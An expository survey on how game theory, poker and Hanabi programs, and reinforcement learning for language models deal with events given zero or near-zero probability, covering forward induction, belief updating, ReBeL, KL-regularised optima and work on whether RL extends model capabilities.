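In Bonanno's game, Ann's surprising first move has a rational explanation. She may plan to carry on at her first move and stop at her second, which is her best plan if she gives Bob more than a 1/3 chance of carrying on. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he expects her to stop at her second move, so he stops at his own move, before she can. If Ann foresees this, she stops at once, as she would under backward induction. If she carries on instead, Bob still believes that she is rational and concludes that she misjudged how he would respond.

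Bob can believe that Ann is rational and that she thought he was too, because carrying on would be rational for him if he expected her to do so again. But he can't believe that she expected him to keep believing in her rationality, since she would then have stopped. Under a solution concept called extensive-form rationalizability, players attribute as many of these layers of belief to their opponents as the moves allow. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) notes that each round of the concept's elimination procedure corresponds to one more layer of strong belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that the procedure leads to the backward-induction outcome in games without ties where players see all earlier moves. In Stalnaker's example, Bob would take Ann's first move as a sign that she meant to carry on to the end, and both would get 3.

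If Bob is also unsure of Ann's aims, he should revise his beliefs about her aims before he doubts her rationality. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) explains that when a player sees a choice that would be irrational for the kind of opponent they expected, they should, if possible, conclude that they face a kind for which it would be rational.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi don't claim that strong belief gives the only correct version of forward induction. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that the results of forward induction depend on which beliefs the players' shared background rules out. Suppose everyone is sure that Ann could never expect Bob to carry on. If she carries on at her first move, that move has no rational explanation, so Bob may think she will carry on again. The players can then reach outcomes that forward induction would otherwise exclude.

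### A choice that no belief can justify

Strong belief can require Bob to attribute odd expectations to Ann. A weaker requirement is that players shouldn't explain a surprise by a choice that would be wrong whatever the chooser expected. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that sequential equilibrium doesn't meet even this requirement.

In their game, two players take turns choosing between a safe option, which costs and pays nothing, and a risky one, which has a cost each time. The risky option is either good, in which case it pays a fixed prize with some probability on each try, or bad, in which case it never pays. One prize therefore proves that it is good. The prize is large enough that, for a player who has won one, choosing the risky option every time from then on is strictly better than any other plan, whatever the other player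 does. The players see each other's choices but not each other's prizes.

Renault and colleagues construct a sequential equilibrium in which, if a player tries the risky option and then makes an unexpected move, the other player is convinced that the risky option yielded a prize. This happens even if the unexpected move is a switch to the safe option, which no rational player would make after winning a prize. Trembles can support this belief if winners switch by mistake far more often than losers do. Equilibria in earlier work by Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack rely on similar beliefs.

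Renault and colleagues therefore restrict what players may believe. If a player chooses the safe option, the other must conclude that all that player's earlier tries failed. If the same player returns to the risky option at the next turn, the other must infer nothing from this. Suppose the risky option is good with probability 1/2, a good one pays on half of all tries, and players A and B have each tried it once. A won nothing and sees B switch to the safe option. In the unrestricted equilibrium, A could become certain that the risky option is good. Under the restriction, A counts two failures and lowers the probability to 1/5.

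For any strategies, exactly one system of beliefs is consistent and satisfies the restriction. To prove that an equilibrium with such beliefs exists, Renault and colleagues remove the safe option from any player who has won a prize. Any sequential equilibrium of the altered game is also an equilibrium of the original game, and its beliefs meet both conditions, though the players may have to randomise.

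The restriction also limits how long players persist with a bad option. Let N be the number of tries that would be best for the two players jointly. If they are optimistic enough to start and don't randomise, they make more than N − 2 tries but fewer than 2N. Without requirements on off-path behaviour, they make about 2.3N tries in some Nash equilibria.

This restriction is easier to defend than forward induction in general, because it doesn't depend on what the players expect of each other. It does assume that winners rarely choose the safe option by mistake. If winners and losers were equally likely to make that mistake, the mistake would be no evidence of whether a player had won.

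### When the other player may be faulty

If a program takes Ann's place in Bonanno's game, Bob may be able to estimate how likely each explanation for a surprising move is. Suppose the program continues when he was nearly sure it would stop. His response should depend on whether the cause of that move will also affect the program's next one.

| Explanation | Program's second move | Evidence that would support it |
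|---|---|---|
| One-off slip | Stops | The error doesn't recur when the program faces the same position again |
| Lasting fault, such as a reversed sign that makes it prefer lower payoffs | Carries on | The same error recurs, including in copies of the program |
| Different aim, such as the highest total payoff | Carries on | Its choices in other games fit that aim |
| Sound program that expects Bob to carry on | Stops | Its code or record shows that it expects this of opponents |

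Let s be the prior probability of a one-off slip at the first move, g that of a sound program that expects Bob to carry on, and f the combined probability of the faults and aims that make the program carry on twice. Once Bob gives these explanations positive probability, the surprising move no longer has probability zero and Bayes' rule applies. If he ignores the small chance of a second slip, the probability that the program carries on again is f/(s + g + f). Bob should carry on if this is above 1/3, which is true when f is more than half of s + g. For example, if s and g are each one in a thousand, he should carry on if f is above one in a thousand.

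Assuming independent trembles makes sense for a random hardware error but not for a bug, which is likely to affect both moves. Strong belief in rationality makes sense if Bob has good reason to think the program is well tested. If faults are common, it can lead him to mistake a bug for a clever plan, because he must prefer any rational explanation to a fault, however unlikely it is that the program has the expectations that explanation requires. If the program was meant to maximise its own payoff, carrying on a second time would reveal a fault, because it would be taking 2 instead of 3. But a Bob who strongly believes in its rationality stops the game before then, so he never sees that move.

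## How do game-playing programs handle moves their models excluded?

A program that plays a card game with hidden hands has to infer what its opponent holds from the opponent's moves. It relies on a model of how the opponent plays, so any move the model excludes has probability zero. A theorist can leave open what to believe after such a move, but the program needs a belief before it can choose its reply.

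### Public belief states

Many of these programs keep track of a public belief state. This consists of everything that all the players have seen, such as the betting so far, together with a probability distribution over each player's private information. Suppose a player's assumed policy takes action a with probability π(a | h) when holding hand h. When the player takes that action, the program changes the probability β(h) of each hand to

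β(h) × π(a | h) / Σ β(h′) × π(a | h′),

where the sum covers every hand the player could hold.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example from Kuhn poker, a game with only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and get one card. The first player can check or bet another chip. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call, and then the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. After a check, the second player can bet. Suppose the first player's policy is to always check with a jack or queen, and to check two-thirds of the time with a king.

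| First player's card | Belief before | Probability of checking | Belief after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Queen | 1/3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| King | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 |

These probabilities are public, so they don't reflect the second player's own card. A second player who holds the queen rules it out and gives the jack 0.6 and the king 0.4.

The formula works only if the assumed policy makes the observed move with at least one possible hand. For example, Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which the first player checks with every card. If a program assumes this policy and the first player bets, the formula gives 0/0 for the probability of each card.

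The missing belief matters if the second player holds the queen. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, while folding loses one. The two replies are equally good if the probability of a jack is 1/4. In equilibrium, a player with the queen calls one bet in three, which makes sense only if they believe that probability is exactly 1/4. A program that assumed even odds instead would always call. An opponent who knew this could bet every king and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

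The figure of 1/4 comes from nearby equilibria in which the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. A first player who bets therefore holds the jack with probability 1/4, and this stays true as both betting rates approach zero.

### Bets of an unmodelled size

In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Programs have usually solved a simplified game with a few bet sizes, so most real bets are missing from the model.

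Early poker programs translated a bet their model excluded into one it included. Suppose the model includes bets of half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets three-quarters of the pot. In 2013, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a rule for choosing between the two. They based it on a simple game in which the right reply to a bet of x times the pot is to call with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 for half the pot, 4/7 for three-quarters and 1/2 for the full pot. Under their rule, the program treats the three-quarters bet as half the pot with probability 3/7 and as the full pot with probability 4/7, which makes its overall probability of calling 4/7.

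Translation gives the right calling rate in the simple game, but leaves the program with the wrong pot size. If the pot was 100 and the program calls a bet of 75, the pot is now 250, but the program plays on as if it were 200 or 300.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Sandholm built in 2017, instead added the opponent's actual bet to the model and re-solved the rest of the game during play. This method, called nested subgame solving, tracks the pot size correctly, but the program still has to decide which hands the opponent would bet this way.

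Libratus and DeepStack, another poker program, handled bets their models excluded by using opt-out values. An opt-out value is the program's estimate of what the opponent could have earned with a given hand without making the bet. The program estimates this for each hand the opponent might hold, then looks for a reply that makes the bet unprofitable for every hand.

In Kuhn poker, a program can find the equilibrium reply to a bet it gave probability zero without estimating the probability that the bettor holds a jack. It can instead choose a reply that leaves the first player nothing to gain by betting. In the equilibrium where the first player always checks, that player earns 7/6 on average with a king and −1 with a jack. Suppose the first player bets instead, and the second player always calls with a king, always folds a jack, and calls with a queen with probability c. Betting then earns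 the first player an average of 1 + c/2 with a king and −(1 + 3c)/2 with a jack. The first player doesn't gain by betting a king if c is at most 1/3, or by betting a jack if c is at least 1/3, so c must be 1/3.

If the opt-out values are exact, the opponent can't profit from the surprising bet. This protects the program only in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues report in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) that the extra constraints hurt performance in practice, and that every earlier program of this kind had used unprotected search for at least some decisions. Libratus still beat top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 39. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

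### ReBeL

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, uses a neural network to estimate how much a public belief state is worth to each player with each possible hand. It can then look a few moves ahead and use these estimates instead of searching to the end of the game.

The network needs training on belief states that will come up after surprising moves. DeepStack's designers trained theirs on random belief states, using hand-made features and expert knowledge to keep the task manageable. Brown and colleagues found that a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful in a shortened version of hold'em. ReBeL instead learns by playing against itself, with one player taking random actions with a small probability. This covers positions that can be reached when one player deviates. Positions that can be reached only if both players deviate don't affect the equilibrium, so exploring them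 would only make training less efficient.

The researchers also randomised the bet sizes and the players' stacks during training. In play, ReBeL considered at most nine actions at a time. If an opponent made a bet that wasn't among them, ReBeL added it to the subgame.

ReBeL doesn't have access to its opponent's policy, so it has to assume one. Brown and colleagues show that it is unsafe to assume the opponent follows the program's approximate solution. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever someone plays scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each, and scissors 20 per cent. Suppose a program's approximate solution gives rock 40.01 per cent and paper 39.99 per cent. If the program treats this as the opponent's true policy, its best reply is always paper, and an opponent who anticipates this can win every time with scissors.

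ReBeL repeatedly adjusts both players' policies so that their average over many rounds of adjustment approaches an equilibrium. In play, it picks one of these rounds at random and assumes that both players are following the policies from that round. Its replies vary with the round it picks, but on average they approximate an equilibrium.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. It took at most five seconds per decision. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 thousandths per hand, with an estimated standard deviation of 78.

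Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL approximates a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, if its value network is accurate enough. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent makes moves that the program gave probability zero. But it may not take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. For example, if a bad bet would lose the opponent two chips against the best reply, an equilibrium strategy may choose a reply that lets the opponent keep them. The proof doesn't cover games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum.

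A bet added to the model may still get zero probability in the new solution. The algorithm usually starts with all actions equally likely, so averaging over many rounds leaves a small probability on actions it soon dropped. If the bet's average probability is 3/1,000 with one hand and 1/1,000 with another, equally likely hand, the program will give the first hand a probability of 75 per cent after seeing the bet. These small probabilities act as trembles, but their relative size depends on how quickly the algorithm dropped the bet with each hand. A policy from a single round may give the bet zero probability with every hand, in which case Bayes' rule gives 0/0 again.

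### Adding a reward for randomness

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) describes a later approach that keeps every action's probability positive by design. It addresses a problem with treating public belief states as positions in an ordinary game, which amounts to assuming that players announce their policies as they play. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, if the first player announces the equilibrium policy, the second player does equally well with any reply, including one that is easy to exploit in the real game. An equilibrium of the game with announcements can therefore be as exploitable as any strategy in the original game.

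Sokota and colleagues remove this problem by giving each player a small bonus for randomising. With this bonus, the equilibrium is unique, and they prove that it is the same in both games. A best-responding opponent can gain at most α × T × |log ε|, where α is the weight of the bonus, T is the number of moves, and ε is the smallest probability that the reference policy, which the bonus favours, gives to any action. For two moves with three actions each, a uniform reference policy and α = 0.01, this limit is about 0.022.

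The bonus also prevents the 0/0. Its value rises infinitely steeply as an action's probability leaves zero, so the equilibrium gives every action some probability. Suppose betting costs a player 1 chip more than checking with one hand and 2 chips more with another, and the hands are equally likely. If these costs stay fixed, the odds of betting are e^(−1/α) with the first hand and e^(−2/α) with the second. After a bet, the probability that the player has the first hand is 87 per cent with α = 0.5 and over 99.9 per cent with α = 0.1. As the bonus shrinks, the program increasingly attributes the bet to the hand with which betting costs less. Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition, which ignores payoffs, doesn't require this.

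In small experiments on the modified rock-paper-scissors game, strategies learned without the bonus stayed highly exploitable, while a bonus that shrank over time brought exploitability down to zero. Sokota and colleagues hadn't yet tested the approach in a large poker program, but they note that it would avoid several restrictions of earlier methods. For instance, ReBeL must follow each search policy to the end of the subgame it searched, and opt-out values need a separate estimate that self-play doesn't supply.

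### Reading a partner's moves in Hanabi

The same belief states appear in cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order, and the team can score at most 25 points.

In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a program whose public policy specifies, at each turn, an action for every set of cards the player might see. After the player acts, both players discard the sets for which the policy would have chosen a different action. Both run the same policy with the same random seed, so an exact update never rules out the true cards.

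The real program uses approximations, though. It tracks each card separately and estimates the update from a sample of possible hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests. A small sample can rule out a card that a player actually holds. "To ensure stability", Foerster and colleagues therefore mixed in 1 per cent of a simpler belief, based only on the literal hints and the cards still unaccounted for. If this simpler belief gives a card a probability of 20 per cent, the mixture gives it at least 0.2 per cent.

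The mixture is a convention. No theorem supports the figure of 1 per cent, and 10 per cent also worked. The mixture also gives limited protection, because the main part of the belief multiplies the likelihoods of successive actions, so a card given zero probability there stays at zero. If later hints exclude every other card, the main part becomes undefined (0/0).

The program averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 two-player games and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of them. The best hand-coded program averaged 23.37. About 40 per cent of the information players conveyed came from conventions they developed in training. For example, after a hint about red or yellow cards, the partner played its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time.

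These conventions can mislead a partner who didn't train with the program. A stranger may hint "red" only to point out the red cards. The program's model gives that hint positive probability, so the program can apply Bayes' rule, but it reaches the wrong conclusion.

Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses both problems. During training, the program interprets past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, but plans its future moves with the policy it is learning. If the reference policy chooses at random among the legal moves, every legal move has positive probability and conveys only its literal content. Designers can then repeat the process using the newly trained policy as the reference. Garrido-Merchán describes the method as a remedy for beliefs that don't match the policy under evaluation. A program trained for only one round doesn't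 use the information that conventions carry. The random reference policy is also a convention, chosen because strangers can share it without practising together.

### Computing the beliefs along with the strategies

Poker programs can often do without a justified belief after every move their models excluded, because Nash equilibrium doesn't require one. Sequential equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium do require such beliefs, and recent algorithms compute them explicitly.

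Cao and Dang compute a sequential equilibrium by gradually changing an easy game into the target game. In the easy game, each player's best strategy is to stay at a chosen starting point that gives every action positive probability. As a parameter t falls from 1 to 0, the real payoffs replace the reward for staying there. The strategies along the way serve as the trembles that define the players' beliefs. Cao and Dang prove that, for almost any small adjustment to the equations, a smooth path leads to a sequential equilibrium. The proof covers finite games with any number of players, if they never forget what they knew or did.

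They compared the method with Gambit, a standard game-theory package, on two small games with known solutions. In one, the exact probabilities were 2/7 (about 0.285714) and 1/8. Gambit gave 0.284830 and 0.125367, while the new method gave 0.285710 and 0.125000. They also solved sets of ten random games, all tiny compared with poker. The faster version of their method took about 36 seconds on average for the smallest three-player games and 37 minutes for the seven-player ones, with one run lasting more than two hours.

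Konicki and colleagues adapted counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which most of the poker programs use to adjust their strategies. CFR measures how much better each alternative action would have done (its regret), then shifts probability towards the actions that would have done best. It weights each regret by how likely the other players are to let play reach the position, so a position they never allow has no influence. The new algorithm, PBE-CFR, drops this weighting and assumes at each information set that play has arrived there. If the current strategies make that impossible, it divides its belief equally among the positions ranked highest in Bonanno's plausibility order.

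The even spread is a convention that Bonanno's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't require. In Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen who follows it after an excluded bet would assign a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 to the opponent holding the jack. The always-check equilibrium requires a probability of 1/4, so the convention rules it out, although Bonanno's definition allows it.

Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Their evidence for other two-player games comes from experiments on about 2,000 games derived from variants of the card game Goofspiel in which players can't see the card that chance has drawn. After 500 rounds, the most a player could gain by changing one action at any information set averaged about 0.01, in games with final payoffs of around 10. After 5,000 rounds, it was 0.007 in the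 smaller games and nearly 0.01 in the larger ones. PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but the times were of the same order of magnitude.

They also used it to decide which strategies to add to a simplified model of a larger game. It usually produced better models than ordinary CFR in a Goofspiel variant with many hidden moves, but had no clear advantage in a bargaining game, where players soon learned most of the relevant information.

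### Theories that leave the case open

Some theoretical work avoids the problem by leaving beliefs undefined after events of probability zero. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, study players who remember only recent events, and define beliefs only "at conditioning histories of positive probability". This is enough to show that an equilibrium between such players is close to a Nash equilibrium of the full game when their memory is long enough, but it doesn't determine what a player should believe or do after an excluded move.

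Sang and Maheshwari also assume that public beliefs don't depend on the players' strategies. If so, a player could take the belief from any other strategy that allows the observed history. But poker violates this assumption, because the correct belief after a check depends on whether the player always checks or bets a third of their kings.

Wei and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator*, give a rule for updating on choices that had probability zero. In their model, people decide one after another whether to buy a product of unknown quality. Each person has a private signal about the quality and can see earlier decisions, and a coordinator offers advice for a fee. Sometimes a person who has declined the advice makes a choice that the assumed strategy rules out for every private signal, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Wei and Anastasopoulos then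 treat every strategy the person might have used as equally likely. Averaged over these strategies, the choice has probability 1/2 whatever the signal, so the previous belief doesn't change.

This differs from adopting a uniform belief about quality. An observer who thought the product 90 per cent likely to be good still thinks so, whereas a uniform belief would lower the figure to 50 per cent. Keeping the old belief is reasonable if the surprising choice was a random error, but not if people with bad news are more likely to make it. In Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen would, under either rule, think the opponent equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The player would therefore call every bet and lose money to an opponent who bets only kings.

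## Can training raise a probability that starts at zero?

Some poker programs leave a little probability on moves they have dropped. Language models give every possible text some probability, so in theory training never has to raise a probability from exactly zero. But some training methods use only text the model writes, so a very improbable text may never come up in training.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

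pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Since e^z is positive for every finite score, no token gets probability zero. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too.

### How zeros arise in practice

Computers round very small numbers to zero. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A token whose score is 18 below the highest has a probability of at most e^(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. Training programs usually avoid this by calculating the logarithm of the probability directly from the scores.

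Truncated sampling sets some tokens' probabilities to zero to stop the model from picking tokens that make little sense. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the highest one. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets this fraction at 0.02. If the most likely token has probability 0.6, the cut-off is 0.012, and a token with probability 0.01 is set to zero.

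The model still assigns probabilities to what would follow a dropped token, because the network calculates a distribution for any text it receives. In this respect it resembles a conditional probability system, which takes conditional probabilities as basic.

### Learning from examples and from attempts

In supervised training on existing text, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.7 when p is 1/2 and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the increase is largest when p is near zero.

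In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right output and 0 otherwise, the average update to the right output's score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that output. This is close to zero when p is tiny.

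Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, the right one starts with a probability of one in a million, and each step changes the scores by a tenth of the gradient. Supervised training on the right output takes about 74 steps to raise its probability to 1/2. Reinforcement learning that followed the expected gradient exactly would take about 5 million steps.

In a real run, the model learns nothing about the right output until it happens to produce it, so the run doesn't follow the average. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several improved methods on a graph-search task that the model never solved, and none of them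 fixed this problem.

### The best result under a penalty

Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting distribution q. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)),

where R(y) is the reward for output y and β is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from q. To find the best π, define

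π*(y) = q(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J(π) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

If q(y) is zero, π*(y) is zero however large the reward. But a reward that is large relative to β can raise even a tiny positive probability close to one. Suppose the right output starts at one in a million and has a reward of 1, while every other output has a reward of 0. Its optimal probability is 2.2 per cent with β = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent with β = 0.05.

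The training run may never get there, though. If the model makes 16 attempts per step for 1,000 steps, the chance that the right output appears at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^16,000 ≈ 1.6 per cent,

assuming that updates from other outputs don't change its probability in the meantime. An even chance of seeing it once would take about 43,000 steps.

### "The Invisible Leash"

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. Earlier versions of the paper contained a theorem that a trained model gives probability zero to every output the starting model gave probability zero. According to the proof, the model never samples such an output, so no update can raise its probability.

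The theorem rarely applies, because a softmax model gives every output a probability above zero. A second theorem covers outputs that are possible but too rare to sample. It shows that K steps of learning from wrong answers can multiply the probability of a T-token output by at most e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size. This factor was treated as negligible, but with 1,000 tokens, 1,000 steps and η = 0.00001, it is about 485 million, which would allow a probability of one in a billion to rise to nearly 1/2.

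The paper's claims have softened. Its subtitle was once "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" and now reads "May or May Not" (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Earlier versions also included a claimed proof that this training always makes a model's outputs less varied, but the current one gives a counterexample. According to the current version, training can also bring very improbable solutions within practical reach.

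The current version focuses on practical support, the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Each model made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most mathematics questions. The table shows how many questions each trained model gained or lost compared with its starting model, across mathematics and other subjects.

| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
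|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

The chance of solving a lost question hasn't fallen to zero. After 8,192 failures, it could still be as high as 0.037 per cent per attempt, at 95 per cent confidence. Some rarely solved questions also enter or leave the count by luck, but luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and every model tested had more losses than gains.

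The trained models were still much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model solved 96 per cent of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model. Both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same mathematics data in two ways. After supervised training, it solved at least as many questions within 256 attempts as before on all six benchmarks, while after reinforcement learning it solved fewer on four. These results fit the fact that supervised examples can teach a model solutions it would rarely find itself.

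Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion about 20 released models. Much of their improvement came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the net gain on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5 per cent remained in that group after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

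### Evidence of new abilities

Other experiments show large gains on tasks where the starting model had no recorded success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the model couldn't have already seen solutions. The starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

The model learned nothing when researchers rewarded only complete solutions, so they first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions slightly, which was enough for training to continue with the stricter reward. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

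These results don't contradict the support theorem, because zero successes in 12,800 attempts are still consistent with an average success rate of about 0.02 per cent. But they show that a starting model's failure in a large sample is a poor guide to what it can learn. The same applies to *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), in which a vision-language model's success rate on mazes with two turns rose from zero in 512 attempts to about 10 per cent. The paper calls the earlier failure a "total absence" of valid solutions, but 512 failed attempts aren't enough to establish that.

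Reinforcement learning can also make more problems solvable than it makes unsolvable. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where models write formal specifications for programs, 33 of 300 problems were solved within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The gap between the models narrowed as the number of attempts grew, so the starting model might have solved some of those 33 with more attempts.

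Long tasks show how training can produce something new from familiar parts. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step's probability to 0.9, the model completes the task about 12 per cent of the time.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in agents that use tools over many turns. The starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as much probability as its own, but it assigned the trained agent's complete successful runs far less probability than the trained agent did. Part of that difference may come from wording, since two runs can solve a task in the same way and describe it differently. Individual actions weren't consistently better after training,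 but the agents recovered from mistakes more often.

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) studied when a model can learn the right steps from a reward for the final answer. For each step, they divide the probability of success if the model takes it by the probability of success if it doesn't. Training reinforces the step if this ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. If the right steps have a clear enough advantage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. But the analysis assumes the model keeps trying until it succeeds before each update, so it doesn't count the attempts needed to get a first success.

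Experiments disagree about whether models can learn to combine skills without any examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five parts only if they had already seen two-part examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on arithmetic puzzles could solve puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. Different starting models and tasks may explain the disagreement.

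### Protecting rare outputs

The formula for π* multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so no right answer becomes less likely. When models lose solutions, the cause must therefore be how training approximates this optimum.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace one cause to the number of attempts per update. Let μ be the probability of any right answer and τ the probability of a rare kind of right answer. A group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers, but none of the rare kind, with probability

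(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

Such an update can make the common solutions more likely and the rare one less likely. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the probabilities are as follows.

| Attempts per group | Chance of learning without the rare solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

The model often learns nothing from small groups of answers, while very large groups usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, a common size, do the most damage. Plyusov and colleagues reduce the damage by multiplying each update by (1 − the share of right answers)^γ, where a higher γ discounts easy questions more. With γ = 1, a group with seven right answers out of eight gets a weight of 1/8. The method raised the share of mathematics problems that one 7-billion-parameter model solved within 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent.

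Huang and colleagues protect individual tokens. They found that training suppresses words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method adds a penalty when an unsuccessful attempt would make such a token rarer, provided the token is above the min-p cut-off. Like the supervised loss, the penalty grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. The method improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.66 percentage points over earlier methods.

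Both methods preserve what the model can already find. Developers can help it reach a solution it never samples by adding supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems. Prakash and Buvanesh solved their graph-search task by adding easier problems, without changing the algorithm. Partial credit works only if some attempts earn more of it than others.

### Actions missing from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as driving logs, and can't try anything new. If nobody in the record took a certain action in a certain situation, the observed frequency of each result is 0/0. Reweighting the record doesn't help, because the usual method divides by the probability that the original decision-maker took the action.

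Many programs nevertheless give the missing action a value. In Q-learning, the program estimates the value of action a in situation s by averaging

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

over the recorded cases, where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is now a discount on future rewards. The maximum covers every action a′, including those missing from the record, whose values a neural network extrapolates from other cases.

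Suppose the recorded action is worth 5 and four missing actions are worth 4 each, but the network estimates the missing ones at 1, 3, 5 and 7. These estimates are right on average, but the program takes the maximum, 7, and uses this inflated value to evaluate earlier situations. An agent that could act would try the action and discover the mistake. This error is the reverse of the one in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent undervalued the action it never took.

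Three standard remedies date from 2019 to 2021. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions similar to those in the record. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions that the record doesn't support. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating missing ones. Another option penalises departures from the recorded behaviour. If the penalty is the divergence used above, the formula for π* applies with the recorded behaviour as q, and any action that q gives probability zero stays at zero.

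In the example, each remedy should lead the program to choose the recorded action, which is the correct choice. But it would choose the same action even if one of the missing actions were really worth 9. The record would be identical in both cases, so developers sometimes follow offline training with a period in which the program can try new actions, often in a simulator.

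## How do language models react to true reports they treat as impossible?

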